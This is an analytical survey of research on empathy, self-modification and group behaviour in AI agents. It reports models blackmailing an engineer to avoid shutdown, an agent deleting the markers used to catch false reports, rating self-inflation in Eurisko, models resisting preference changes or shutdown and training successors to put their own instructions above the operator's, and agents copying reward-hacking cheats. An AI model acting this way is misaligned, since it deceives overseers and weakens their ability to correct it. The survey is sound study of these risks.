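A Partner that started at its ideal energy level and never ate would last about 333 steps, so agents with only cognitive empathy hardly helped. Surprisingly, agents that shared the Partner's distress but misread its expressions still kept it alive much longer than 333 steps. Yoshida and Man did not find this in the simpler food-sharing game and do not fully understand it. The results without training also varied widely from run to run.

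These experiments give Christov-Moore and colleagues some support, though perhaps not for the claim they would most want supported. The Possessor learned what a hungry expression looks like from being hungry itself. But its own hunger did not make it care about the Partner, since a Possessor scored only on the Partner's discomfort would have had even more reason to pass the food. The method also worked because both agents expressed hunger in exactly the same way, so an AGI with no face could not learn to read human expressions like this.

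The Possessor could not alter its empathy because Yoshida and Man fixed the weight at 0.5. It also could not get relief by moving away, as the train passenger moves away from the crying, because it felt the Partner's hunger at any distance.

The Possessor also could not learn to misread the Partner's feelings for the sake of reward. The part that read expressions learned only from how accurately it recovered the Possessor's own energy level. If it had learned from reward instead, it might have come to read starving faces as contented. Designers of an AGI could likewise keep reward from shaping how it judges people's feelings.

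### Simulated pain and rescue

Yi Zeng's research group in Beijing has built agents on a similar principle using spiking networks, whose units exchange brief pulses as neurons do. *Mirror-Neuron Patterns in AI Alignment* (Wyrick, 2025) describes an early model by Feng, Zeng and Lu that simulates pain and uses a spiking network to imitate the human mirror neuron system. Mirror neurons are brain cells that fire both when an animal does something and when it sees another do the same. The group applied the model to a rescue task, in which one agent has to help another even though doing so sets back its own goal somewhat.

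*Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) takes its scenario from the Chinese story of Sima Guang, a boy who smashed a vat to save a child who had fallen into it. Before it acts, the agent imagines how its actions would turn out for the other agent. It has to weigh the rescue against its own task and the damage it would cause. This is closer to a moral decision than passing food, because helping requires doing something that would normally be wrong.

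The units in these agents communicate in a more brain-like way than those in Yoshida and Man's, but this matters less for the agents' ethics than where their motives come from. In both cases, the researchers rather than the agents decided that another's trouble would matter to an agent, and built that in.

### Units that respond to Frog and Toad

In a master's dissertation, Wyrick studied whether a small network would develop something like mirror neurons by itself, with no shared distress built in.

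The network learned from a game in which two players, Frog and Toad, move along a strip of ground that scrolls only if both keep moving. Rough ground drains their energy. A player with no energy is stuck until it catches a fly or the other player gives it energy. Wyrick generated about six million positions by random play and wrote a rule that labelled each with roughly the best action for Frog (hop, jump, leap or help). The network learned to reproduce these labels. Wyrick tried 50 versions of the network and saved more than 3,500 snapshots during training.

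To measure overlap between self and other, Wyrick compared each unit's average activity when neither player was in distress with its activity when only Frog was and when only Toad was. A unit's score is the smaller of the two increases:

score = min(increase for Frog's distress, increase for Toad's distress)

The overlap index is the average score across all units. One unit, for example, had an average activity of 0.003 when neither player was in distress, 0.039 when only Toad was, and slightly more when only Frog was, so its score was about 0.037. Another unit's activity rose by 0.066 for Toad but by less than 0.005 for Frog. It scored less than 0.005 because it responded mostly to Toad's distress.

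The overlap appeared early, peaked at about the time the network first became competent at the game, then declined steadily as the network kept improving. Wyrick suggests that a network relies on shared patterns most while it is still learning, and less once it can handle the details. If something similar happened in an AGI, ordinary learning could erode its empathy without anyone editing it.

That reading may be too gloomy, because help did not decline with overlap. A snapshot of the network from the 70th round of training, well after the early peak seen in many versions, still chose "help" in about 96% of the positions that called for it. The network had learned to tell Frog from Toad, which a good helper must do to know who is in trouble.

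The overlap may also be partly due to how Wyrick encoded the game. The number 9 represents distress for either player, so a unit that detected 9s would respond to both players and count as a mirror neuron. Some units did respond most strongly when both players were in distress, as expected if their activation increased with the number of 9s. Wyrick instead interprets this as shared representation, on the grounds that the network no longer distinguished between the players.

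All four of the clearest mirror units fed into a unit that made Frog leap, which gets Frog away from rough ground but does nothing for Toad. One route to "help" used no mirror units and depended on units that singled out Toad's distress, while another combined both kinds. So in this network, responding to Toad's trouble as if it were Frog's own led partly to escape.

The network took in a position and produced an action. It could not change its own connections, which changed only through Wyrick's training. It also had no drives. It helped Toad because the labels marked "help" as correct, and with different labels it would have learned to abandon Toad just as readily.

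### Making a language model treat others as itself

If overlap tends to fade, engineers could train a model to have more of it. *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap* (2024), from the company AE Studio, describes a way to do this with language models. The researchers wrote pairs of prompts that were alike except that one referred to the model and the other to someone else. For each pair, they recorded the model's internal activity and calculated

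D(A_self, A_other),

which measures how much the two patterns of activity differ. Training then adjusted the model to make this difference smaller. Nothing in the signal rewards an honest answer. The hope is that a model that represents other people much as it represents itself will have less tendency to deceive them.

The researchers tested this with a scenario in which a would-be burglar asks the model which of two rooms to enter, one containing an expensive item and the other a cheap one. The model counts as deceptive if it recommends the room with the cheap item. They trained each of three models five times, from different random starting points, and gave each trained version 250 examples. The share of deceptive answers fell from 73.6% to 17.2% in the smallest model, and from 100% to 9.3% and 2.7% in the two larger ones. Scores on MT-Bench, a general test of conversational ability, changed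 little.

These effects are large, given that all 15 training runs together took about 65 minutes. But this is an odd test of good character, because many decent people would lie to a burglar, and a model that felt for the owner of the house would have a good reason to.

The model's true answer may also come from confusion rather than honesty. If it no longer clearly distinguishes the burglar's goals from its own, then when asked where the burglar should go, it may answer as if it were choosing a room for itself and name the one with the expensive item.

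Such confusion would also be harmful in other settings. A medical assistant has to account for the fact that a patient does not know what is in the file and may not want the treatment the assistant would choose. General tests of conversation mostly measure writing, reasoning and following instructions, so a model could do well on them and still make these mistakes. In Byrnes's account of human empathy, the brain registers that the stress it echoes is Zoe's, but a model with complete overlap would not register whose stress it was.

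The models may also have learned little beyond the test, and results from one scenario cannot rule this out. The training prompts came from only three templates, and a model that stops lying in scenarios about rooms and burglars may still lie about its own mistakes at work.

The models had no control over this training, but a model with access to its own code might be able to reverse it. The training used a common method called low-rank adaptation, which leaves a model's original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones. A system that could edit itself would only have to remove the additional weights to restore the original model. Whether it would do so depends on whether the training had given it a reason to keep them, and greater overlap between two patterns of activity is not obviously one.

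### Teaching reasons instead of feelings

Researchers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude language models, have directly studied when ethical training carries over to new situations. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) used fictional scenarios that tempted a model to do something clearly wrong, such as blackmailing an engineer who was about to shut it down, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. They did not try to give the models empathy.

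Researchers first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting temptations very similar to those used to test it, but its rate of misconduct fell only from 22% to 15%. They then produced new examples in which the AI also explained its ethical reasons for resisting, and the rate fell to about 3%. With nearly three times as much of this material, it fell to about 1%.

Another kind of training used examples in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and the AI only gave advice. About 3 million tokens (short pieces of text) of these examples worked as well as about 85 million tokens of examples in which the AI resisted temptation. The model trained on advice also did better on a broader automated check of its conduct. This broader improvement is the more valuable result, because nobody can list in advance all the temptations an AGI will meet.

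Training a model on examples close to the test could also hide the problem. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on examples of resisting temptation, almost never blackmailed anyone in the scenarios. But in situations unlike its training, it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had the newer kinds of training. This strengthens the suspicion about self-other overlap. If 10,000 examples can improve a model's score without making it behave much better elsewhere, a few templates about someone else's point of view could do the same.

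Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how it wants Claude to think and behave, and on fictional stories about AIs behaving well. Together these reduced blackmail from 65% to 19%, though few if any of the stories were related to blackmail. In a separate experiment, the benefits of the documents lasted through later training by reward. Some of the stories showed an AI setting boundaries or staying calm in difficult conversations. Such stories might also help an empathic AGI, because an AGI that coped better with people's distress would have less reason to turn its empathy down.

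Yet some of the good behaviour depended on which character the model was playing. In one scenario, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much less when the AI was called Claude than when it had another name. Even after training on the constitution, models gave somewhat different answers when asked what "Claude" believed and what they themselves believed. An AGI whose ethics depended on seeing itself as a particular kind of agent could lose them by coming to see itself differently, without editing its values.

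Claude helped create its own training data by drafting the dilemmas and the advice, then rewriting the advice to fit the constitution more closely. When the researchers skipped this rewriting, the rate of misconduct was 19% instead of about 1%. So a model can help improve its own ethics if it is given a standard. But Anthropic wrote the standard, and the researchers decided what Claude would rewrite and whether to train on it, so Claude had no opportunity to weaken its ethics for its own benefit.

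The results also come from older models and a limited set of tests, and Kutasov and colleagues say they cannot rule out harmful behaviour in situations they did not test. Jack Lindsey, a member of the Anthropic team that studies what happens inside the models, is less hopeful about such training in general. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

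The two accounts are compatible, because Kutasov and colleagues found that some training methods carry over much better than others, while Lindsey's judgment is about how such training usually turns out. Lindsey is also explaining real incidents, including attempts by Claude and other AI systems to break into real people's computer systems and to cover up forbidden actions. Until tests in very different settings show otherwise, it is safer for a designer of an empathic AGI to assume that kindness taught in one setting won't carry over to others.

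Such tests are getting harder to interpret. Lindsey reports that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so what a model writes about its motives may leave out the reasoning that drives its behavior. An AGI might explain its compassion well while acting on another motive. Researchers would then have to look for compassion inside the system. Wyrick's index is an early attempt at this, but it could not distinguish a wish to help Toad from a wish to get away.

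### If the Possessor could delete its empathy

None of these agents could change its own empathy, so their good behaviour is evidence only about what empathy does while an agent has it. An agent that would delete its empathy given the chance could have produced the same results as one that would keep it.

It would not take much to find out more. Suppose Yoshida and Man gave the Possessor a third action, which permanently set the weight on the Partner's discomfort to 0. Imagine that the Possessor is fed and the Partner is hungry. The Possessor's total discomfort is then

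0.05 + 0.5 × 3.00 = 1.55.

The Possessor's discomfort falls to about 0.08 if it passes the food and stays fed itself, and to 0.05 if it deletes its empathy instead. The relief from deletion also lasts, because the Partner's hunger will no longer bother the Possessor at all. The Possessor can then eat at every step and never be hungry again.

This agent learns from the rewards it receives, so it would probably discover the deletion action by accident and come to prefer it, like Everitt and colleagues' hedonistic agent. A Possessor built like their realistic agent would instead predict that deletion would leave the Partner hungry, score that future at 1.55 or worse, and pass the food.

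The experiment could also include a dial that lowered the weight gradually. A Possessor that looks only one step ahead has reason to keep feeding a hungry Partner until the weight drops to about 0.1, where the benefit no longer exceeds the risk to itself. It could therefore lose nearly four-fifths of its empathy and still feed the Partner.

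## Experiments with AI systems that revise themselves

The Possessor could not change the code behind its empathy, but programs that can edit their own rules have existed for more than forty years. Although these programs had no compassion to lose, they show how a system can lower its own standards while trying to improve itself. More recent experiments have asked language models which of their values they would keep.

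### Eurisko

Eurisko was a program that looked for discoveries in fields as different as naval fleet design and computer chips. It used heuristics, or rules of thumb, which it could write, revise, delete and rate by their worth. Lenat, in *EURISKO* (1983), reports that one of the first heuristics the program wrote, called H59, quickly earned almost the maximum rating of 999. He was excited, but he could not see what H59 was doing so well. Whenever Eurisko made a promising conjecture, H59 was adding its own name to the list of discoverers.

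Eurisko favoured whatever it rated highly, so a rule like H59, which inflated its own rating, was bound to do well. An AGI could run into the same problem without wanting to become callous. If it kept every edit that raised its own measure of compassion, it would keep edits that distorted the measure as well as those that made it kinder.

Lenat found this kind of cheating hard to prevent, because the heuristics had access to all of Eurisko's code, including any safeguard he might add. He eventually set aside a small part of the code that the rest of the program could not change. Waser later cited this in support of emotions that an AI cannot edit. Eurisko also wrote a heuristic that called for deleting every heuristic the program had written, including itself. Eurisko happened to delete that heuristic among the first, which ended the problem. Lenat calls this lucky, since Eurisko could have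 lost much of what it had learned if it had deleted the heuristics in a different order.

Many of Eurisko's edits failed. Lenat had made its control code editable so that the program could improve it, but its changes to that code always caused bugs. Eurisko sometimes learned from a failed edit. It once loosened a heuristic's conditions by replacing an "and" with an "or", but the new version was useless, so Eurisko deleted it and wrote a rule against making that replacement again. Self-revision can therefore make a system more careful about revising itself, at least when its mistakes are easy to notice, but a slight loss of compassion might be harder to detect.

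### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Language models have made self-editing programs far more competent. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) adapts Schmidhuber's design for a program that may change itself only after proving that the change will help. This version tests each change instead of requiring a proof.

The system starts with one coding agent, made up of a language model and a small program that lets the model run commands and edit files. In each round, it picks an agent from an archive, favouring agents with high scores and few descendants. The chosen agent reads the logs of its own attempts at test problems, proposes an improvement and writes it into a copy of its program. If the new agent can still edit code, it joins the archive. Each agent thus builds a successor by editing code, but the language model never changes.

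After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of a set of problems from real software projects, up from 20% for the original. On another test, in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. One useful edit let agents replace a single passage instead of a whole file, and another had them try several solutions and choose the best. The improvements also carried over to a different language model. When the researchers put that model into both agents, the original solved 19% of the software problems and the improved one solved 59.5%.

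The same process can also find ways to raise a score without solving the problem. In a separate experiment, the researchers asked the system to stop agents from claiming results from tools they had never run. One agent raised its score by removing the markers that the check used to detect false reports, much as H59 had done four decades earlier.

Zhang and colleagues found no sign of malicious behaviour. They ran the agents in an isolated environment and did not let them change the procedure for choosing parents and testing offspring. But that procedure measured only coding ability, so an agent that had become careless about people's privacy could have entered the archive as easily as any other. Two of the best agent's ancestors also scored worse than their parents. Keeping lower-scoring versions helps the search find better coding agents, but a similar search for better AGIs could keep a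 version that cared less about people, and that version might do harm before any of its descendants improved.

Some other systems let the agent change more of itself. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes two, Hyperagents and Gödel Agent, that can edit even the procedure they use to modify themselves. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes another, Live-SWE-Agent, that rewrites its tools while working on a task, which presumably leaves people little time to check a change before it takes effect. Zhang and colleagues instead suggest giving a self-improving system an unmodifiable part that can evaluate the rest and halt it. This would extend Lenat's remedy, but like any seal, it would fail once the system became capable enough to get around it.

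### Accidental losses of safety

Most self-improving agents make less drastic changes. They keep notes on past tasks, train on exercises they set themselves, write tools, or rearrange the steps they work through. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) tested whether such changes make agents less safe. The table shows their results for notes and working steps, and the effect of a simple written instruction they tried as a remedy.

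| What changed | What they measured | Before | After | With the remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A coding agent's notes on its past work | Harmful requests refused | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| The same notes | Harmful requests carried out | 0.6% | 20.6% | 13.1% |
| Records of past actions and the feedback on them | Unsafe responses | 0% | 71.8% | 51.4% |
| The steps an agent works through | Harmful requests refused | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |
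| The same steps | Harmful requests carried out | 54.4% | 83.1% | 77.5% |

The coding agent spent three rounds solving ordinary software problems and summarising what worked. Its notes were about completing tasks, and when it could read them, it refused far fewer harmful requests, although nobody had retrained the model. This is ordinary learning, the first of the four kinds of self-modification, and it weakened a safeguard unrelated to what the agent was learning.

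The records of feedback had a more specific effect, leading agents to repeat what had earned approval before. In one test, a medical agent's history showed patients responding well to reassurance. When a user reported having been shot, the agent offered reassurance and suggested deep breathing. An AGI whose sympathy had drifted from people's welfare to their smiles might fail in the same way. The researchers wrote most of these histories by hand, so the 71.8% shows how strongly models follow a misleading record, not how often they would acquire one. But they also let a customer service agent build up its own history over 100 simulated conversations. It stayed safe for about fifty, then granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and began giving refunds that it should have refused.

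The result for working steps may not show a moral decline, though it looks like the worst one in the table. The agent originally answered each request once. After 20 rounds of optimisation on coding problems, it answered three times and picked the best answer, which tended to be the most detailed. For the final response to be a refusal, all three attempts probably had to be refusals. If each attempt independently had the original 36.3% chance of being a refusal, all three would be refusals about 5% of the time (0.363³), close to the 5.6% that Shao and colleagues measured. So the model may have been exactly as willing to refuse as before. For an AGI, this means that an edit could leave every part of its compassion intact and still produce callous behaviour, because of how the parts fit together.

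The second kind of self-modification, choosing one's own experiences, also reduced safety. Shao and colleagues examined models that had set themselves coding exercises and trained on the solutions. All of them became less safe, even when the exercises contained nothing harmful, and in two models tracked during training the decline was gradual. An agent that chose its own lessons in using a computer stopped refusing harmful instructions and lost its caution about phishing websites. Extra safety training afterwards raised one model's rate of safe responses only from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its rate before it trained itself. The loss of safety was a side effect, because these systems chose exercises to become more skilful, not to shape their desires as someone does by avoiding cigarettes.

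The tests of tools are weaker evidence of drift. Agents wrote or reused tools unsafely in about two-thirds of cases. When offered outside software with malicious code hidden in it, even the most cautious model refused only 7% of the time. Telling that model to check for danger first raised its refusal rate to 69%. But the researchers had no earlier, safer version of these agents to compare them with, so the agents may have been careless from the start.

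*SEABench* (2026) criticizes earlier work on misevolution more broadly, arguing that comparing agents before and after self-improvement does not show that it caused any particular failure. This objection is fair for the averages but less so for the refund case, where the logs show what the agent learned and when. *Practice Makes Unsafe* (2026) examines in detail one way self-improvement can lead to failures. An agent can succeed at a task by unsafe means and save the method as a reusable skill, which then spreads to later tasks. The study's remedy, which checks skills from the time an agent writes them until it reuses them, blocked the spread, and one version left the agents nearly as useful as before.

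Training an agent to have good habits beforehand may not be enough. In *Alignment Tipping Process*, Han, Xiong and colleagues (2025) gave models mathematics problems that they could solve either by reasoning alone, for which 0.2 points were deducted, or with a coding tool, for which 0.7 were deducted. A correct answer earned 1.2 points on an easy problem and 5 on a hard one. Using the tool therefore made sense on a hard problem if it raised the chance of a correct answer by more than 10 percentage points. On an easy problem it had to raise the chance by more than about 42 percentage points, so skipping the tool usually made sense.

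The models carried this lesson over to the hard problems. One small model, trained with rewards to use the tool, used it on 57% of hard problems at first but on only 17% after five rounds of easy ones. Its accuracy on hard problems fell from 59% to 45%. Without that training, the same model fell only from 55% to 50%, so the trained version ended up slightly less accurate. Using a tool is not a moral commitment, but an AGI that spent months on routine requests where considering people's feelings made no difference might similarly stop considering them when it mattered.

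These losses are easier to reverse than an AGI's might be. Han and colleagues showed the model a record of earlier rounds each time, and Shao's coding agent read its notes in the same way. Deleting the record or the notes should restore the original behaviour. A brain-like AGI would store what it learned in the same network as its desires, so nobody could delete a month of bad lessons without losing the good ones.

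### Asking models whether to accept new preferences

None of the agents that became less safe had decided to become less safe. *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (Hao and Ho, 2026) asked models directly about changes to themselves. In one scenario, a model that checks records for a company learns of a proposed update that would replace its stable preferences with different ones. Both sets of preferences meet the company's requirements, and the operator leaves the decision to the model.

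One of the five models tested usually would not answer. The other four declined new preferences in 94% to 100% of their decisions, but declined a new objective less consistently, between 31% and 97% of the time. Three of the four usually accepted a restart that would end their running process, while the fourth always declined it. Most of these models therefore protected their preferences more than their own continued operation.

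Gandhi's choice tells us more, however, because he knows what the pill would do and is turning down money. The models gained nothing by accepting and were not told what either set of preferences contained. When the untrained models configured a successor to themselves, they gave it their own preferences 98% of the time. But when Hao and Ho asked them to configure a successor to an unrelated system, the models kept that system's preferences in 88% to 100% of cases. This suggests a simpler explanation, that the models may just tend to leave preferences as they are, whichever system has them.

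The models' resistance to new preferences also depended on what they had learned to identify with. Hao and Ho trained copies of each model on 1,200 short exchanges that stated what the model was but expressed no preferences and recommended no actions. Copies that had learned to identify with their whole family of models, past and future, declined new preferences about 47% of the time, averaged over the same four models. Copies that had learned to identify with their preferences declined 98% of the time, the same as models without this training. So if an AGI's makers relied on it to protect its own compassion, a change in how it described itself might weaken that protection without affecting the compassion.

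The training also affected control over successors. When the untrained models chose how a successor would see itself, in 96% of cases they made it a separate individual that followed the operator's instructions. Copies that identified with their family, goals or preferences did this in only 41% to 46% of cases. In most of the others, they trained the successor to regard itself as their continuation, and in up to 17% they had it put their instructions above the operator's. An AGI that cared about people might pass on its compassion this way, but it would pass on its mistakes just as readily and leave the operator less able to correct them.

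In each of these cases, a model with no access to its own weights answered a single hypothetical question. Some evidence from training also suggests that models sometimes act to keep their current values when developers try to change them.

### Letting models rewrite their own instructions

In other experiments, models made changes that took effect. *Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build* (2026) assigned coding agents different values, such as openness or conservation, and compared their scores on a programming benchmark. When agents could revise their values in every round, the differences between their scores shrank to about a third of their size. Agents that started with openness, one of the best values for the task, scored lower than those that had to keep it, while agents that started with conservation scored higher than those that had to keep theirs. The assigned values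 apparently had little influence once the agents could change them, and changing them did not reliably improve performance.

In *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, Stroganov (2026) let six models write their own system prompts, the instructions a model reads before each conversation. Each model started with an empty prompt, wrote a draft, tested it in conversations, and then either adopted it or stopped. In some runs the model had no goal, in others it had to make itself better by its own definition, and in the rest it had to make itself happier.

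The values the models wrote down were mostly reassuring. Honesty, clarity and curiosity appeared in most runs of every model, usually from the first version on. A search of the 134 prompts that models wrote without a goal found no words related to domination, deception or seeking power. Two Claude models stopped revising on their own in all 18 of their runs, typically after a few rounds. GPT-4o stopped in only one of its nine runs, and it was still revising after 101 rounds in a run that Stroganov extended.

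But a model's stated values and its behaviour can change independently. Stroganov generated answers under successive versions of the prompts and had the model, using the earlier prompt, judge them blind. In 20 comparisons, GPT-4o could not reliably tell its new versions from its old ones, though it had described the changes as major advances. GPT-5.1 preferred the old version in 8 comparisons and the new one in 3. It had kept adopting changes that its earlier version would have rejected more often than accepted, an error that can in theory compound. In 631 notes explaining and evaluating their changes, the models never considered that a result from one test conversation might be due to chance. An AGI that checked its compassion this casually could easily approve an edit that reduced it.

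The instruction to become happier comes closest to the situation of an AGI that finds its distress code, because it gives the model a reason to put its own state ahead of other people's. On average, 99% of the prompts that models wrote to improve themselves mentioned the user, compared with 31% of those they wrote to become happier. Both kinds of prompt mentioned people in general about equally often. GPT-5.1 filled its prompts with permissions to relax, such as "not a test you must pass". In one run, Claude Sonnet 4.5 cut its instructions to eight words: "Truth over performance. Curiosity as pleasure. Thinking together." This removed every explicit mention of being helpful, and the model worked as well as before in its own tests.

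That last result also shows why we can learn little from these experiments about a decision to remove empathy. Claude could delete the words and stay helpful because of its training, which it had no means of editing. The experiment also didn't give any of the models distress at other people's suffering that an edit could relieve. The Possessor with a deletion action would have such distress, and its edit would be permanent, but it could not think about what kind of agent it wanted to be. A real test would need an agent that can reflect on its values as these models can, is worse off in some way because of its empathy, and can remove it.

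## Experiments that compare AI agents alone and in groups

Most of the systems in those experiments modified themselves alone. An AGI would probably work alongside other agents, and researchers have begun to measure whether the same language model behaves differently in a group.

### Copying a teammate's cheat

The largest set of experiments gave agents programming problems in which one of the tests that checked the code required a wrong answer, so correct code always failed it. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments with six commercial models and 20,111 agents, counting each session in which a model submitted work as one agent. The instructions forbade writing code just to satisfy particular tests and told agents to stop and explain if they could not finish. An agent could act honestly by submitting correct code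 and failing, or by reporting the faulty test, or it could cheat by writing code that returned the wrong answer the test required.

GPT-5.6 Luna, the OpenAI model used in most of the experiments, cheated 7% of the time when it worked alone. Vaid also put it in teams of 4 and 16, where each agent could open a file of the code its teammates had submitted in the previous round. The file labelled code that passed the visible tests "accepted" and all other code "rejected". Agents that could see a teammate's accepted cheating code cheated 94% of the time, compared with 4% for agents that could see only honest work. Both groups used the same model and had the same rule against cheating.

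Being on a team had almost no effect by itself, though. In the first round, when the file was still empty, 33% of team agents cheated, but Vaid traced this to a sentence in the team instructions saying that code passing the visible tests would count as accepted. Lone agents that read this sentence cheated in 30 of 68 cases. Team agents that had an empty file and did not read the sentence cheated in only 4 of 68, about as often as lone agents that had not read it. The agents were responding to evidence about what would pass, whether it came from the instructions or from a teammate's success.

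The effect of seeing a single accepted cheat varied widely by model. It raised the cheating rate from 9% to 86% in GPT-4.1 but only from 17% to 58% in GPT-5.6 Terra. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. This may not hold in every setting or for every Claude model, since Vaid cites other researchers who found that Claude Opus 4.7 copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

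Agents that had seen an accepted cheat were also more likely to cheat on new work in the same conversation. When they received a different problem and an empty file, 70% cheated, compared with 32% of agents that had started with an empty file. Most of the effect disappeared when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, and the rate fell to 39%.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw six neighbours' code from the previous round, without labels. Each network had one planted agent that always cheated and 64 that were always honest. When the honest agents stayed silent, the share of agents cheating on the first problem rose from 11% to 30% in three rounds. Agents with at least one cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the rest. This comparison is weaker evidence of copying than the others, because Vaid planted only one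 cheater in each network and neighbours could influence each other. On a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule, so cheating does not spread on every task.

### Why rejecting the cheat did not stop it

If agents copy whatever a group approves, a cheat should stop spreading when the group rejects it. Vaid tested this by changing what agents could read about a cheat. The figures below are for GPT-5.6 Luna and come from several experiments, so small differences between them mean little.

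| What the agent could see | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| An accepted cheat | 96% |
| An accepted cheat, and a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised its author | 68% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had judged, and nearly always rejected | 34% |
| An accepted cheat, and a warning from an honest teammate | 82% |
| An unlabelled cheat, and the same warning | 20% |

Agents cheated less when a reviewer had read the cheat's code and rejected it, but a third still cheated. This is probably because a visible cheat gives an agent both permission and a method. Agents often mentioned that a cheat had been accepted when they explained why they had copied it. Rejection removes that permission, but agents can still see working code for a problem where every correct solution fails. Even lone agents cheated more after seeing a cheat with no author or label, in 12 of 60 cases instead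 of 4. Honest teammates could also increase cheating unintentionally. When agents saw six of them fail the faulty test, 14% cheated, compared with none when the file was empty.

So a society of AGIs that publicly condemned all offences might also teach its members how to commit those offences. Vaid suggests testing whether deleting a rejected cheat from the shared file works better than labelling it.

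Warnings from honest agents worked well if they came early. When agents could see one unlabelled cheat, 61 of 80 cheated if nobody objected, 12 did after one warning in the team chat, and 2 did after two. In the networks, cheating was at 12% after three rounds with warnings, compared with 30% without them. But once the cheat had been accepted, most agents ignored the warning. Where the warning appeared also mattered, since an honest agent's note in the file of submitted code had almost no effect.

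Vaid planted the first cheat in most of these experiments, and every task was a programming problem with one faulty test. Incidents outside the laboratory are harder to interpret. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* suggests that agents that picked up exploits from a shared message board had probably found the board because they were already looking for ways to cheat.

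### A teammate who confesses

Peers had a much smaller effect in another experiment from the same month. In *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?*, Ozer, Akgul and Chakravorty (2026) formed 420 teams, each with three agents running the same model and a fourth that followed a script. Each agent had a different task with a faulty test, and its instructions described three earlier failures that the team lead had criticised. The scripted agent then either said that it had cheated and that everyone does, said that it had left the test failing and explained why, or stayed silent.

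| Model | Silent teammate | Honest teammate | Cheating teammate |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 78% | 45% | 98% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 78% | 73% | 90% |
| Kimi K3 | 83% | 73% | 77% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 100% | 98% | 98% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| All seven models | 63% | 56% | 66% |

On average, the confession raised cheating by about 3 percentage points, and the honest example lowered it by about 7. DeepSeek accounts for much of both changes. It usually tried an honest solution first, so it was still undecided when the teammate's message arrived. GPT-5.6 Sol had usually written the cheat into its code by then, and it never read the message.

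The results fit Vaid's better than they seem to, because Ozer and colleagues' cheating teammate supplied no code that the others could copy and no sign that anyone had accepted its work. A team with a silent teammate also cheated about as much as the same models had alone in an earlier study (78% in both cases for DeepSeek), which again suggests that merely having a teammate has little effect on cheating.

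Some agents adopted the teammate's excuse as well as its behaviour. Among agents that cheated, 14% described cheating as normal after the teammate confessed, compared with 3% when the teammate was silent. Some called it "the team norm", although their only evidence was one message from a stranger. Herd thinks people adopt such excuses to keep thinking well of themselves, but these agents adopted them even though nobody had designed them to care about their self-image.

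### Discussion and majority opinion

Being in a group can also change an agent's moral judgments. Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues (2025), in *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One*, gave six models moral dilemmas, such as whether to push one person to their death to save five. Each model rated how acceptable the act was from 1 to 7, first alone and then in discussion with one or two copies of itself.

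After discussion, all six models rated it more acceptable to harm one person directly for the benefit of others, although GPT-4.1 changed only in groups of three. For these dilemmas, the odds of a higher rating rose by about 80%. Ratings did not change significantly when the harm was indirect, as when someone flips a switch.

People shift in the same direction when they discuss such cases, apparently because groups pay more attention to consequences. The models seemed to shift for various reasons, and Llama 3.3, for instance, also became more accepting of some choices with worse outcomes. These explanations are less certain than the shift itself, because the results for individual models do not all match the pooled ones. The discussions also ran for up to six rounds, so some of the change may come from longer deliberation rather than from being in a group. And sacrificing one person to save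 five is not obviously corrupt. But someone who tested a single model and relied on its reluctance to harm people could be surprised by what three copies of it agreed to do.

An agent may also change its answer without hearing any arguments. In De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, the researchers repeatedly picked one agent from a group, showed it the others' opinions on a question, and asked which of two opinions it supported. Across nine models and 100 pairs of opinions, the chance of its choosing opinion A nearly always fitted the formula

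P = ½ × [1 + tanh(β(m + h))].

Here m runs from −1, when everyone supports opinion B, to 1, when everyone supports A. The model's tendency to follow the majority is β, and its own leaning towards A is h. (The function tanh turns any number into one between −1 and 1.)

Suppose β is 2 and h is 0.1. If the group is evenly split, an agent chooses A about 60% of the time. If 45 of 50 agents support B, then m is −0.8 and an agent chooses A only 6% of the time. That is less than the 10% who support A now, so support for A shrinks and the group stays with B, even though its members lean toward A. With a stronger leaning of h = 0.3, an agent would choose A 12% of the time, and the group would gradually return to A.

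For Gemma 3 27B, more than 60% of the opinion pairs fell in the range where such a majority can last, compared with about 30% for ChatGPT. In one test, the researchers added 35 agents with a fixed opinion to a group of 50. The group kept that opinion after the researchers removed the 35 agents. De Marzo and colleagues call this misalignment, but they mean only that a group ends up opposing what it would have chosen from an even start. The same conformity could restrain badly inclined agents if they joined a well-behaved majority. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2025) reports that interaction can strengthen a model's biases, override them or create new ones, and that these effects do not simply grow with the size of the group.

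### Talking about a shared resource

Communication usually helps agents cooperate. In simulations from *Cooperate or Collapse* (2024), language models shared a renewable resource such as a stock of fish, and those that could not talk overused it by 22% compared with those that could. Even when they could talk, most groups failed to preserve the resource, as *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) points out.

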